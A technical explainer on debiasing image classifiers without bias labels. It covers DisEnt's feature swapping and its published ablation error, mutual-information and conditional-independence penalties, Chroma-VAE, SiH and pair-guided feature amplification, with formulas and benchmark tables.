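If the ten digits are equally common, a colour taken from a random image is the usual colour for a given digit one time in ten. Shuffling therefore raises the share of conflicting combinations, which pair a shape with an unusual colour, from 1% to about 90%. In a batch of 256, about 230 of the swapped vectors are conflicting, compared with two or three of the original images.

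With two equally common classes, half of the random pairings are conflicting, so shuffling raises the conflicting share on BFFHQ from 0.5% to about 50%. Before the shuffle, nearly three in four batches of 64 faces contain no conflicting face. Afterwards, a typical batch has about 32 conflicting combinations. In both cases, shuffling produces the conflicting share of an unbiased dataset.

A swapped vector needs two labels because its halves come from different images. The table shows an example in which a red zero and a green seven exchange colours.

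| Vector | Shape from | Colour from | Label for C_i | Label for C_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | red zero | red zero | 0 | 0 |
| original | green seven | green seven | 7 | 7 |
| swapped | red zero | green seven | 0 | 7 |
| swapped | green seven | red zero | 7 | 0 |

The intrinsic classifier has to name the digit whose shape it receives, and the bias classifier has to name the digit that usually has the colour it receives. With ỹ for the label that comes with the bias vector, the loss for the swapped vectors is

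L_swap = W(z) · CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_swap_b · GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ),

and the total loss is L_dis + λ_swap · L_swap.

The label ỹ serves as a rough colour label, so nobody has to annotate colour by hand. It is correct for the 99% of images that are aligned. When the colour comes from a green zero, C_b receives the label 0 for green, which contradicts the usual pairing of colour and digit, but GCE gives such examples little influence.

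*Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same losses on graphs, explains why the label moves with the bias vector. This preserves their correlation, so the bias branch continues to learn the bias. If C_b instead had to predict 0 for the shape of a zero combined with the colour green, colour would be useless to it, and it would have to use the shape information in z_i. It would then start to classify green zeros correctly, and their relative difficulty weights would drop.

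The swapped vectors have the opposite effect on the intrinsic classifier, C_i. The colour in z̃_b no longer predicts the digit, so C_i makes mistakes if it relies on that colour through the weights v_k. This discourages C_i from using the bias vector, which gradient blocking alone does not do.

L_swap uses the weight W(z) of the image that supplied the shape. In the earlier worked example, a red zero had a weight of 0.05 and a green zero 0.81, and the red zero keeps its low weight even after it is paired with green. With these weights, shapes from aligned images still receive more than 85% of the total weight in the intrinsic part of L_swap, because there are 99 aligned images for every conflicting one. These shapes add variety that the 491 conflicting digits lack.

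*EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of gender debiasing for speech emotion recognition, includes DisEnt and calls swapping its key innovation. *BiaSwap* (2021) also uses swapping, but it exchanges the bias between whole images. It uses a GCE-trained classifier to sort the training images into those that follow the bias and those that contradict it, then trains an autoencoder, a network that encodes images and reconstructs them, to transfer the bias from one image to another. A person can see what changed in the resulting images. DisEnt shuffles vectors within a batch, which takes almost no computation and needs no image generator, but nobody can inspect a swapped vector directly because it is a list of numbers.

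### Why swapping has to wait

DisEnt starts swapping only after 10,000 training iterations. Lee and colleagues explain that the two vectors are still poorly separated early in training, so the swapped vectors would act as noise.

If the intrinsic encoder still records colour, the swap loss does nothing to remove it. Suppose the z_i of a red zero represents "round and red". DisEnt pairs it with the colour vector z_b of a green seven and gives C_i the label 0. The combination is meant to be conflicting, but C_i can still classify it correctly by using the red in z_i to predict "zero". The swap loss therefore only trains C_i to ignore the colour in z_b.

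Swapping too early could even increase the amount of colour in z_i. While z_b is a reliable source of colour, also encoding it in z_i does less to reduce the loss. Once swapping makes z_b unreliable, the only colour that still predicts the digit is in z_i, so keeping it there can reduce the loss. The intrinsic encoder has to learn to leave colour out of z_i from the real conflicting images, through their higher weights, and it needs time to do this before swapping begins.

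Fan and colleagues found evidence that the benefit of swapping depends on how well the encoder separates the two kinds of feature. They turned coloured digit images into graphs of at most 75 small patches, with the bias in the background colour, and made similar graphs from pictures of clothing and Japanese characters. When they applied DisEnt to these graphs, swapping seldom improved the results and sometimes made them worse.

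Their own method, DisC, adds a step before the encoders. A small network gives each edge of the graph a probability c of belonging to the part that defines the class, and the remaining 1 − c counts towards the bias part. Each encoder then receives a differently weighted graph, whereas both of DisEnt's encoders receive the whole image. With this step in place, swapping did improve accuracy. When 90% of the digit graphs had the usual background colour for their class, accuracy on unbiased graphs was 29.0% for a standard graph network, 56.7% for DisEnt with the same type of network, and 78.1% for DisC. The better separation before encoding probably explains much of the difference, although weighting edges also suits graphs better than a general method for images does.

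The right time to start swapping varies. GEAR starts after 8 epochs on one dataset and 11 on the other. DisEnt starts after 10,000 iterations, which is about 47 epochs on Colored MNIST and about 33 on BFFHQ. Biased models memorise quickly, so after a wait this long the bias branch may already have learned some of the images it was supposed to get wrong.

### The training loop

Training then goes as follows:

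1. Take a batch of images with their class labels: 256 for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, or 64 for BFFHQ.
2. Run both encoders on every image and join the two vectors into z.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of both classifiers and, from these, the relative difficulty weight of each image.
4. Compute L_dis, with weighted cross-entropy for the intrinsic branch and GCE for the bias branch.
5. After the first 10,000 iterations, also shuffle the bias vectors within the batch together with their labels, and compute L_swap with the weights from step 3.
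6. Update each encoder and its classifier using only the terms that belong to their branch.

The method has three loss weights, but only λ_swap has much effect. The other two, λ_dis and λ_swap_b, always had the same value in the reported experiments, so they just scale the bias branch's whole loss by a constant. Gradient blocking stops this constant from affecting the intrinsic branch, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels its effect on the bias branch by adjusting the step sizes.

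At prediction time, DisEnt runs both encoders on the new image, joins their vectors without swapping, and uses C_i's output. It no longer needs the bias classifier C_b, but it must keep the bias encoder because C_i takes the full vector as input. LfF, by contrast, can discard its biased model after training. Keeping the bias encoder leaves colour among the inputs to DisEnt's final decision, so any weight C_i still gives z_b will affect the prediction.

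How much influence remains depends partly on λ_swap. Lee and colleagues set it to 1 for digits, so original and swapped vectors count equally. Ignoring the difficulty weights, the colour in the bias vector is then the usual one for the digit in about (99% + 10%) / 2, or 55%, of what C_i trains on. That is far below 99% but still well above the 10% that would make colour useless. On BFFHQ, λ_swap was only 0.1, which gives

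(0.995 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.1 ≈ 95%.

On faces, then, swapping only slightly weakens the link between the bias vector and the class. The difficulty weights weaken it further, and C_i gains less from the bias vector if z_i already predicts age well. But the loss doesn't fully prevent C_i from using gender.

### The original results

Lee and colleagues compared DisEnt with ordinary training, LfF and ReBias, the method designed for biases in colour and texture. The table gives averages over three runs, measured on unbiased test data for the first two datasets and on conflicting faces for BFFHQ.

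| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Ordinary training | ReBias | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2% | 70.5% | 52.5% | 65.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.1% | 87.4% | 61.9% | 81.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.9% | 92.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2% | 97.0% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 22.3% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.8% | 25.7% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
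| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.1% | 31.7% | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

DisEnt beat ordinary training and LfF in every row. It led LfF by 9 to 20 points on digits, but by only 1 to 3 points on the other two datasets. At conflict ratios of 0.5% and 5% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, that lead was within the variation between runs.

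The lead on digits may also be partly due to a weak result for LfF. LfF scored 61.9% at a conflict ratio of 1%, well below the 74.0% that Nam and colleagues reported for their own version of the dataset. The two papers may have used different colours or settings, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the gap raises some doubt about the 20-point advantage.

ReBias did best on digits, where its assumption about colour was correct. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it was no better than ordinary training at the two lowest conflict ratios. Another method, EnD, used the true bias labels during training but scored only 49.5% on digits at a 1% conflict ratio, slightly below ordinary training.

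These scores are also consistent with the argument that swapped vectors provide variety that repetition cannot. At a conflict ratio of 1%, oversampling the true conflicting images from the narrow pool gave 67.2% on digits and 33.1% on objects. DisEnt reached 81.7% and 36.5% with the same few conflicting images and no bias labels. On digits, DisEnt came close to the 83.8% from the varied pool with 128 conflicting images per batch. On objects, it stayed more than 10 points below the corresponding 47.0%, so its swapped features were a much poorer substitute for real conflicting images than on digits.

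### What each step contributed

The paper's ablation study adds the parts of DisEnt one at a time. Its published table contains an error. The table lists 52.31% for the complete method on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a conflict ratio of 1%, but the main results list 36.49% for the same setting.

The ablation table in the paper's first version, from July 2021, had an extra column for BAR, the dataset of action photographs. In that table, the complete method scores 36.49% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 52.31% (standard deviation 1.00) on BAR. The published version dropped the BAR column but printed the 52.31% and its standard deviation under Corrupted CIFAR-10. The correct figure is therefore 36.49%, which also matches the main results in both versions. The next table uses the first version's figures, with a conflict ratio of 0.5% for BFFHQ and 1% for the other datasets.

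| Version of DisEnt | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BAR | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 52.1% | 25.8% | 35.3% | 56.9% |
| two branches, no swapping | 74.0% | 27.7% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| swapping from the start | 72.3% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| swapping after 10,000 iterations | 81.7% | 36.5% | 52.3% | 63.9% |

The error in the published table makes it look as if delaying the swap adds almost 20 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10, when the true gain is 3.7 points.

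Most of the improvement on digits and BAR came from training two branches with reweighting, before any swapping. On BAR, delayed swapping added half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ, swapping helped more than the two branches alone. Without it, the two-branch network scored 27.7% against LfF's 33.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 59.4% against 62.2% on BFFHQ. Splitting the encoder therefore does not always improve on using two separate networks.

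In Lee and colleagues' experiments, delayed swapping did better than swapping from the beginning on all four datasets, by 2 to 9 points. The delay may not be the whole reason, because the researchers began lowering the learning rate only after swapping had started, so the two versions may have followed different learning-rate schedules. Lee and colleagues also write that swapping from the beginning makes performance worse, but it did worse than no swapping only on digits and BAR, by under 2 points, and did better than no swapping on the other two datasets.

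In *Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found similarly modest gains from swapping. They used DisEnt's losses and gradient blocking for a classifier that has to adapt to one environment after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Their two encoders are small networks that take CLIP's image features as input. Swapping starts after 1,000 steps and takes the bias vector from an image of the previous environment.

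Splitting the features raised average accuracy by 3.3 points on deepfakes from different generators, 1.7 points on household objects against changing backgrounds, and 8.3 points on pictures in different artistic styles. Swapping, which Guo and colleagues added last, raised it by another 1.2 to 1.3 points on each dataset. These tests measure adaptation to new environments, not accuracy on bias-conflicting images, so they show that the design helps with a related task but do not confirm that it removes a particular bias.

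### An incomplete split

In a statement on limitations, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DisEnt still has difficulty learning completely disentangled vectors. The first version of the statement refers to a check in which shuffling the bias vectors at test time cut accuracy on BAR from 65.2% to 39.0%, so C_i must have been using them.

The two reasons they give are that conflicting examples are extremely scarce and that attributes such as age and gender are closely intertwined in real photographs. Swapping was meant to solve the scarcity, but it does so only partly. It gives the classifiers many more combinations, but the intrinsic encoder still has to learn what to leave out of z_i from the original conflicting images: 491 digits, 96 faces, or 14 photographs in the 1% version of BAR.

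Lee and colleagues add that fully separating the features might require components designed by hand for particular kinds of bias. Someone would then have to know the bias before training begins, which is the requirement DisEnt was meant to avoid.

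## Which other training objectives keep the two parts separate?

DisEnt uses gradient blocking and feature swapping, but no term in its loss directly penalises colour in the intrinsic vector z_i. A penalty on whatever the two vectors have in common could be added, but on biased data the simplest version can reach its target only by destroying information.

### Why independence is the wrong target

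Two vectors are statistically independent if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The usual measure of dependence is their mutual information, I(z_i ; z_b), the number of bits either reveals about the other. It is zero only when they are independent.

In an ideal split, z_i determines the class y and z_b determines the bias attribute b. In a biased dataset, y and b also reveal a lot about each other. The two vectors must therefore share at least as much information as the two attributes do:

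I(z_i ; z_b) ≥ I(y ; b).

Take two equally common classes with 99% of examples aligned. The class alone has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and 0.08 bits of it remain once the bias attribute is known, so

I(y ; b) = H(y) − H(y | b) = 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits.

For the ten coloured digits at the same conflict ratio, the result is 3.32 − 0.11 = 3.21 bits.

If a penalty forced I(z_i ; z_b) to zero while z_b still encoded the bias attribute b exactly, z_i would contain no information about b. It could then contain at most 0.08 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the class, because b already determines the rest. A classifier using only z_i could be right at most about 67% of the time on data like the training set, where guessing gives 50%. If z_i instead determined the class exactly, z_b could contain at most 0.08 bits about b.

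*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proves that if two attributes are correlated, two independent vectors cannot each hold all the information about their own attribute. This is true even when every training example has labels for both attributes.

In practice, the penalty is one term among several, so training usually reaches a compromise and loses only some of the information. A small penalty may even be useful if it mainly removes duplicated details. But zero is a harmless target for the penalty only when the class and the bias attribute are uncorrelated, in which case there is no bias to remove.

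The target is nevertheless still used, particularly in medical work. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) trains two encoders on images of skin lesions without bias labels and minimises the mutual information between their outputs. A small network learns to predict one encoder's output from the other's, and the penalty is how much better it does on real pairs than on random ones. *Robust Multimodal Representation Learning in Healthcare* (2026) has the same aim but estimates the mutual information differently. *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) uses cross-entropy and GCE branches like DisEnt's and requires their features to be uncorrelated. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) has labels for the bias attribute but still penalises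 any dependence between the two parts.

### Independence given an attribute

The remedy is to penalise only the dependence that the correlation between class and bias does not explain. Funke and colleagues illustrate this with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head. Wealth largely explains the link, so among equally wealthy countries, chocolate consumption is a much weaker predictor of prizes.

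For the two vectors, the corresponding conditions are

I(z_i ; z_b | y) = 0 and I(z_i ; z_b | b) = 0.

Among zeros, the intrinsic vector z_i should be independent of the bias vector z_b, and the same should hold among red digits. If z_b records colour, the first condition guarantees that z_i doesn't help predict colour once the digit is known, which is one of the requirements for an ideal split.

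A linear example from Funke and colleagues shows the difference. They take two attributes with a correlation of 0.8 and measure each with some noise, giving x₁ and x₂. A linear model has to recover both attributes from x₁ and x₂. The table gives the model's formula for the first attribute and the share of the attributes' variance that the model explains.

| Objective | Estimate of the first attribute | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
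|---|---|---|---|
| prediction error only | 0.81 x₁ + 0.14 x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| with independence | 1.07 x₁ − 0.46 x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| with conditional independence | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model in the first row uses x₂ to compensate for the noise in x₁, which helps only while the attributes stay correlated. Under the independence constraint, the model has to subtract part of x₂ to make its two estimates uncorrelated. Because the true attributes are correlated, this model fits even the training data badly. Under conditional independence, each estimate uses only its own measurement. This model loses one point on the training data and no more when the correlation disappears.

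A neural network needs an approximation, because nobody can compute these quantities exactly for its vectors. The method takes the images in a batch that share one attribute value, such as all the zeros, and shuffles their bias vectors. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell the real pairs of vectors from the shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The encoder minimises

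CE(C_i(z_i), y) + CE(C_b(z_b), b) + Σ [log D(real pair) + log(1 − D(shuffled pair))],

where D is the probability the discriminator gives to a pair being real, and the sum covers shuffles within each class and within each value of the bias attribute.

This stops z_i from copying the colour. If z_i did copy it, some shuffled zeros would combine a "red" intrinsic vector with a "green" bias vector, and the discriminator could detect the mismatch. DisEnt also shuffles bias vectors, but it does so across all classes and without a discriminator, so it doesn't penalise such a mismatch.

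Funke and colleagues tested the method on CelebA faces, selected so that gender and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. The network had to predict both. The table gives its error rate in each group on validation data with the same correlation.

| Objective | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prediction loss only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
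| with independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| with conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

Plain independence reduced errors on the rare faces but made errors on the common ones five to six times as frequent. The unweighted average error rate over the four groups fell only from 23% to 22%. Conditional independence lowered this average to about 16%, although the rare groups still had at least twice the error rate of the common ones.

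The main drawback is that conditioning on b requires bias labels. In a further test with as few as 513 labels per attribute, down from 10,260, conditional independence still did best when the correlation changed. But someone must know which attribute to label, and the shuffling works only for attributes with separate values, such as smiling or not smiling. The method also becomes more demanding as the number of attributes and values grows.

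### What is left without bias labels

A method without bias labels can still condition on the class, because every training image has a class label. It would shuffle bias vectors only among images of the same digit and drop the condition on b.

The remaining condition can detect very little of the bias. Within a class, the information z_i holds about the bias attribute is I(z_i ; b | y). This cannot exceed H(b | y), the uncertainty about the bias once the class is known, which is 0.08 bits in the two-class example and 0.11 bits for the coloured digits. In the two-class example, an intrinsic vector that recorded the bias perfectly would hold one bit about it, but 0.92 bits of that would be indistinguishable from information about the class, so the penalty could apply only to the remaining 0.08.

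In a batch of digits, for example, nearly all zeros are red. Exchanging the colour vectors of two red zeros creates no mismatch if the intrinsic and colour vectors both record only "red", though the discriminator might detect the exchange if both recorded the exact shade. Otherwise, only a zero in an unusual colour can reveal that the intrinsic vector contains colour. A batch of 256 digits has about 26 zeros, and in roughly three out of four batches none of them has an unusual colour. Errors in estimating mutual information between long vectors could also easily hide a signal of 0.08 bits.

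Giving conflicting examples more weight would strengthen the signal. If they made up 13% of the total weight, as in the worked example for LfF, H(b | y) would rise to 0.56 bits for two classes. But the weights would have to come from a biased model, whose mistakes would carry over into the penalty. Without bias labels, a method therefore needs a further assumption about how the bias differs from the class.

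### Chroma-VAE

One such assumption is that the bias takes less information to record than the intrinsic features. A single number can distinguish red from green, while recording the shape of a handwritten digit takes many. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to collect the bias in a small part of the latent vector. A 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, calls this general approach latent-space splitting.

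The method is built on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network in which an encoder compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder reconstructs the image from that vector. Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which rises as the reconstruction becomes more accurate and falls as the latent vector holds more information about the image.

Chroma-VAE divides the latent vector into a small part, z_b, and a larger part, z_i. The decoder uses both, but the classifier uses only z_b, so the loss for one image is

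L = −ELBO(x) + λ · CE(C_b(z_b), y),

where λ sets the weight of the classification term. Because z_b is small and has to predict the class, it should fill up with the most compact predictive cue. The other part has to supply whatever else the decoder needs. After this stage, the encoder stays fixed, and a second classifier learns to predict the class from z_i alone. Only the second classifier makes the final predictions.

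Yang and colleagues first checked the assumption by adding a small blue square to 90% of the blond faces in CelebA. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair, then trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from the classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the square sharply but the faces poorly. Among hidden layers of 4, 32 and 128 entries, the smallest was the most likely to respond to the square alone.

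Two things discourage z_i from copying the bias, though neither rules it out. The classification loss does not act on z_i during the first stage, and repeating the colour there uses up information without improving the reconstruction. When the researchers changed the colour of every training digit, the entries of z_i changed less than those of z_b, which suggests that most of the colour information was in z_b. Any colour left in z_i can still bias the second classifier, because it trains on the same biased data with an ordinary loss.

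Their coloured digits differ from the version used elsewhere. There are two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can score at most 75%. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in training, but this relationship is mostly reversed in the hardest test set.

| Classifier | Same colouring as training | Colouring mostly reversed |
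|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| JTT | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| ordinary training on black-and-white digits | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Chroma-VAE, from z_b | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Chroma-VAE, from z_i | 72.5% | 72.4% |

The two Chroma-VAE classifiers behave as intended, one relying on colour and the other hardly affected by it. Oddly, the second classifier beat a network trained on images without colour. The second is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of many similar examples and so is robust to wrong labels. This probably explains some of its lead.

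The method's most distinctive results come from training sets with no conflicting examples, where LfF and DisEnt would have nothing to upweight. The first three rows of the next table cover such sets. In the third, each image joins a digit to a piece of clothing, and the clothing is the class. The X-ray set in the last row had about 10% conflicting images. All figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Class | Bias attribute | Ordinary training | JTT | Chroma-VAE |
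|---|---|---|---|---|
| blond hair | gender | 29.4% | 28.3% | 54.4% |
| attractive | smiling | 21.5% | 30.0% | 53.1% |
| clothing | digit | 0.6% | 0.8% | 73.8% |
| pneumonia | source of the X-ray | 10.3% | 52.3% | 57.8% |

On the X-rays, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the VAE, which probably models X-rays too poorly to preserve the signs of disease.

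Without conflicting examples, nothing in the data shows that the more compact cue is the bias. If the class were the simpler attribute, as when colour is the class and digit shape the bias, z_b would absorb the class and leave the final classifier with the bias. The method may also work less well for biases that take a lot of information to describe, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, an example given by Yang and colleagues. The size of z_b matters too. For the digits, z_b had 8 of the 32 entries, and when given a larger share it began to encode shape as well as colour. Users can check for this by looking at reconstructed images, but the check is harder if they don't know the bias.

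Chroma-VAE also provides some evidence against independence as a target. The setting β controls how strongly a VAE pushes the entries of its latent vector towards independence. Raising β from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on the reversed colours from 72.4% to 62.8%, and raising it to 100 lowered accuracy to 49.4%. Yang and colleagues suspect that colour and digit cannot be separated this way because both are correlated with the label. A higher β also reduces the information in the whole vector, so the test does not show which effect lowered accuracy.

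A few labelled examples can supply the penalty that Chroma-VAE lacks. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) trained a VAE on 60,000 digits whose shape and colour were perfectly correlated, plus 600 examples chosen to break the correlation. Some pairs of these examples shared only their shape or only their colour. The loss pulls the shape vectors of a same-shape pair together and penalises the rest of the latent vector if a classifier can predict the shape from it. This penalty does not conflict with accurate prediction on examples where shape and colour vary separately. The trained model could generate digits in combinations of shape and colour it had never seen, but someone first had to know that colour was the problem and provide suitable examples.

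Yang and colleagues also found that a VAE without the split was no better than ordinary training, and concluded that generative models do not avoid shortcuts by themselves. Later results with stronger models contradict this as a general rule. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) used diffusion and autoregressive models that learn what the inputs of each class look like, and achieved the best results on five standard image and text benchmarks without dividing the features. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a VAE but keeps the whole latent vector. It adds noise to the entries most correlated with the label while training the classifier, which teaches the classifier not to depend on them. Intrinsic features are also correlated with the label, so this approach requires the bias to be more strongly correlated with it than they are.

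### Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias

Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, combine a VAE with the assumption behind LfF, that networks learn the bias first. Their method, SiH, has an intrinsic encoder and a bias encoder, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from both vectors. Unlike in DisEnt, each classifier receives only its own vector. The loss is

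L = (1 − p_b)^q · CE(C_i(z_i), y) + GCE(C_b(z_b), y) + L_VAE,

where p_b is the probability that the bias classifier gives to the correct class, q is 0.7, and L_VAE covers reconstruction and the information cost.

The weight (1 − p_b)^q falls as p_b rises, unlike the weight p^q in GCE, which rises with p. It comes from the focal loss, which other researchers designed to emphasise hard examples. The focal loss weights each example by the model's own error, whereas here the bias classifier's error determines the example's weight in the intrinsic classifier's loss. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the intrinsic classifier's loss cannot change the bias branch through the weight.

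SiH's weight is 0.99 for a green zero with p_b = 0.02 and 0.06 for a red zero with p_b = 0.98, about the same ratio as LfF's relative difficulty weights in the earlier example. Once LfF's main model also gives the red zero a probability of 0.98, both LfF models have the same loss on it, and its relative difficulty weight rises to 0.5. SiH's weight for the red zero stays at 0.06 because it does not depend on the intrinsic classifier. However, the green zero's weight would drop under both methods if the bias classifier memorised the image. SiH's would fall to 0.20 at p_b = 0.90.

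The next table gives unbiased accuracy. The scores for the older methods differ from those in the original papers because the researchers generated a new dataset for each run instead of only changing the network's starting values.

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Ordinary training | LfF | DisEnt | SiH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 59.4% | 68.9% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
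| Colored MNIST | 5% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.3% | 30.0% | 32.0% | 27.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 31.2% | 35.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 46.4% | 55.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 66.8% |

SiH did best on digits when conflicting examples were very rare. At a conflict ratio of 20%, ordinary training beat it by almost 10 points. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that at that ratio the bias is no longer easier to learn than the class. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, LfF beat SiH at conflict ratios of 0.5% and 1%, and the two were level at 5%.

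The new weighting seems to be the useful part of SiH. When the researchers replaced it with the relative difficulty weight, accuracy at a 1% conflict ratio fell from 80.0% to 74.2% on digits and from 35.2% to 31.6% on objects. LfF reached 39.4% on objects with the same kind of weight and no VAE, so the VAE probably lowers accuracy there. Vandenhirtz and colleagues describe it as trading some accuracy for interpretability.

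The method lets a user look for an unknown bias. It changes z_b just enough to alter the bias classifier's prediction, then decodes the result into an image. On digits, this often changed the colour but not the shape, though sometimes it changed nothing visible. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, neither SiH nor DisEnt separated the features well enough for the images to be informative.

That failure is not surprising, because nothing in the loss directly keeps colour out of z_i. The information penalty discourages storing colour in both vectors, but the decoder can take it from either one. The weights only make colour less useful to the intrinsic classifier. One strength of SiH is that the researchers chose its settings without bias labels. They took q from the GCE paper and used held-out training data to decide when to stop training, so SiH is among the few methods that work "without bias labels" in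 the strictest sense.

### Comparing an aligned image with a conflicting one

The methods so far weight examples or divide vectors, but none of them locates the intrinsic features within an image. In *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2024) try to locate these features by comparing two images of the same class. A waterbird over water and a waterbird in a forest share the bird but not the background, so features that occur in both images and help to identify the class are probably intrinsic.

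The method adds this comparison to LfF with BiasEnsemble, so it uses two separate networks instead of one divided vector. To form pairs, it needs conflicting images:

1. Collect the images that most of several briefly trained biased models get wrong.
2. Record the loss of LfF's biased model on each of them early in training, and keep tracking it.
3. Drop any image whose loss falls below that early value. The biased model has since learned to classify it, so it probably has the usual bias attribute.
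4. Pair each training image with a remaining image of the same class.

On BFFHQ at a 1% conflict ratio, 96% of the images with a falling loss were aligned. Many had heavy shadow, blur or unusual make-up, which probably hid the signs of gender from the biased models at first. The final pool contained half of the conflicting faces. It had 0.9 aligned faces for every conflicting one, compared with about ten after the BiasEnsemble filter alone.

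The main model represents each image as a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. For region n of the training image, the method finds the most similar region in its partner and computes two scores. The common-feature score c_n measures how similar the two regions are, with a maximum of 1. The relative-exploitation score r_n compares how much each region contributes to the prediction of the class:

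r_n = [2E′ / (E′ + E)]²,

where E is the contribution of the region in the training image and E′ that of its match in the partner. The feature vector of region n is then multiplied by max(c_n · r_n, 1).

Suppose a wing contributes 0.2 in the water picture and 0.8 in the forest picture. Then r_n is 2.56, and with a similarity of 0.9 the method multiplies the wing's features by 2.3. A patch of water that contributes 0.9, and whose closest match in the forest picture contributes 0.1, gets r_n = 0.04. The multiplier has a lower limit of 1, so the patch's features stay unchanged. The method therefore amplifies neglected features but never suppresses the bias directly.

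If z is the original grid, g(z) the amplified one and x′ the partner image, the loss is

One training objective is L = λ · w · CE(x) + [0.1 · s · |mean z − mean g(z)| + w · CE(g(z))] + s · CE(x′).

Here w is the relative difficulty weight, s is larger for partners whose loss under the biased model has risen, and λ grows from 0 to 1 during this phase. The bracketed terms train the main model to give the neglected features more influence, and the last term trains it on the partner image. The amplified features exclude the bias only if the two images do not share it.

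The next table compares the method with earlier ones. BFFHQ scores are for bias-conflicting faces, and Waterbirds scores are the mean accuracy of the two classes.

| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Ordinary training | DisEnt | LfF with BiasEnsemble | Pair guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 55.6% | 62.1% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 61.0% | 66.0% | 75.1% | 77.6% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 85.5% | 87.6% |
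| Waterbirds | 1% | 58.1% | 60.1% | 62.6% | 65.2% |
| BAR | 1% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 75.1% |

These are each method's best test accuracies during training, so they may be overstated, like the original BiasEnsemble results.

The paper's ablation suggests that comparing regions contributes little on faces. Removing the bracketed guidance terms lowered accuracy on BFFHQ at a 1% conflict ratio from 77.6% to 76.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the last term, which trains on the partner images, lowered accuracy to 74.8%. The guidance terms helped slightly more on Waterbirds (1.4 points) and BAR (1.1 points).

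The choice of partners mattered much more. Park and colleagues used the true bias labels to control the pool of partners on BFFHQ, again at a 1% conflict ratio. With all the conflicting faces and no aligned ones, the method reached 81.4%. Adding one aligned face per conflicting face reduced this to 77.5%, and adding ten reduced it to 70.9%, below LfF with BiasEnsemble. A pool of only a tenth of the conflicting faces, with no aligned ones, still gave 75.8%, so a small pool of conflicting faces worked better than a larger pool of mostly aligned ones.

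Even with perfect partners, the method would not work in every case, because it adjusts whole regions of an image. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may work best when the bias and the intrinsic attribute are in different places, like a bird and its background. The colour and shape of a digit occupy the same pixels, and signs of age and gender overlap in a face, so amplifying a region can strengthen both attributes. Park and colleagues report no results on coloured digits.

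### The objectives compared

| Objective | Information needed besides class labels | Leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the two vectors | none | The target cannot be met on biased data without losing class or bias information. |
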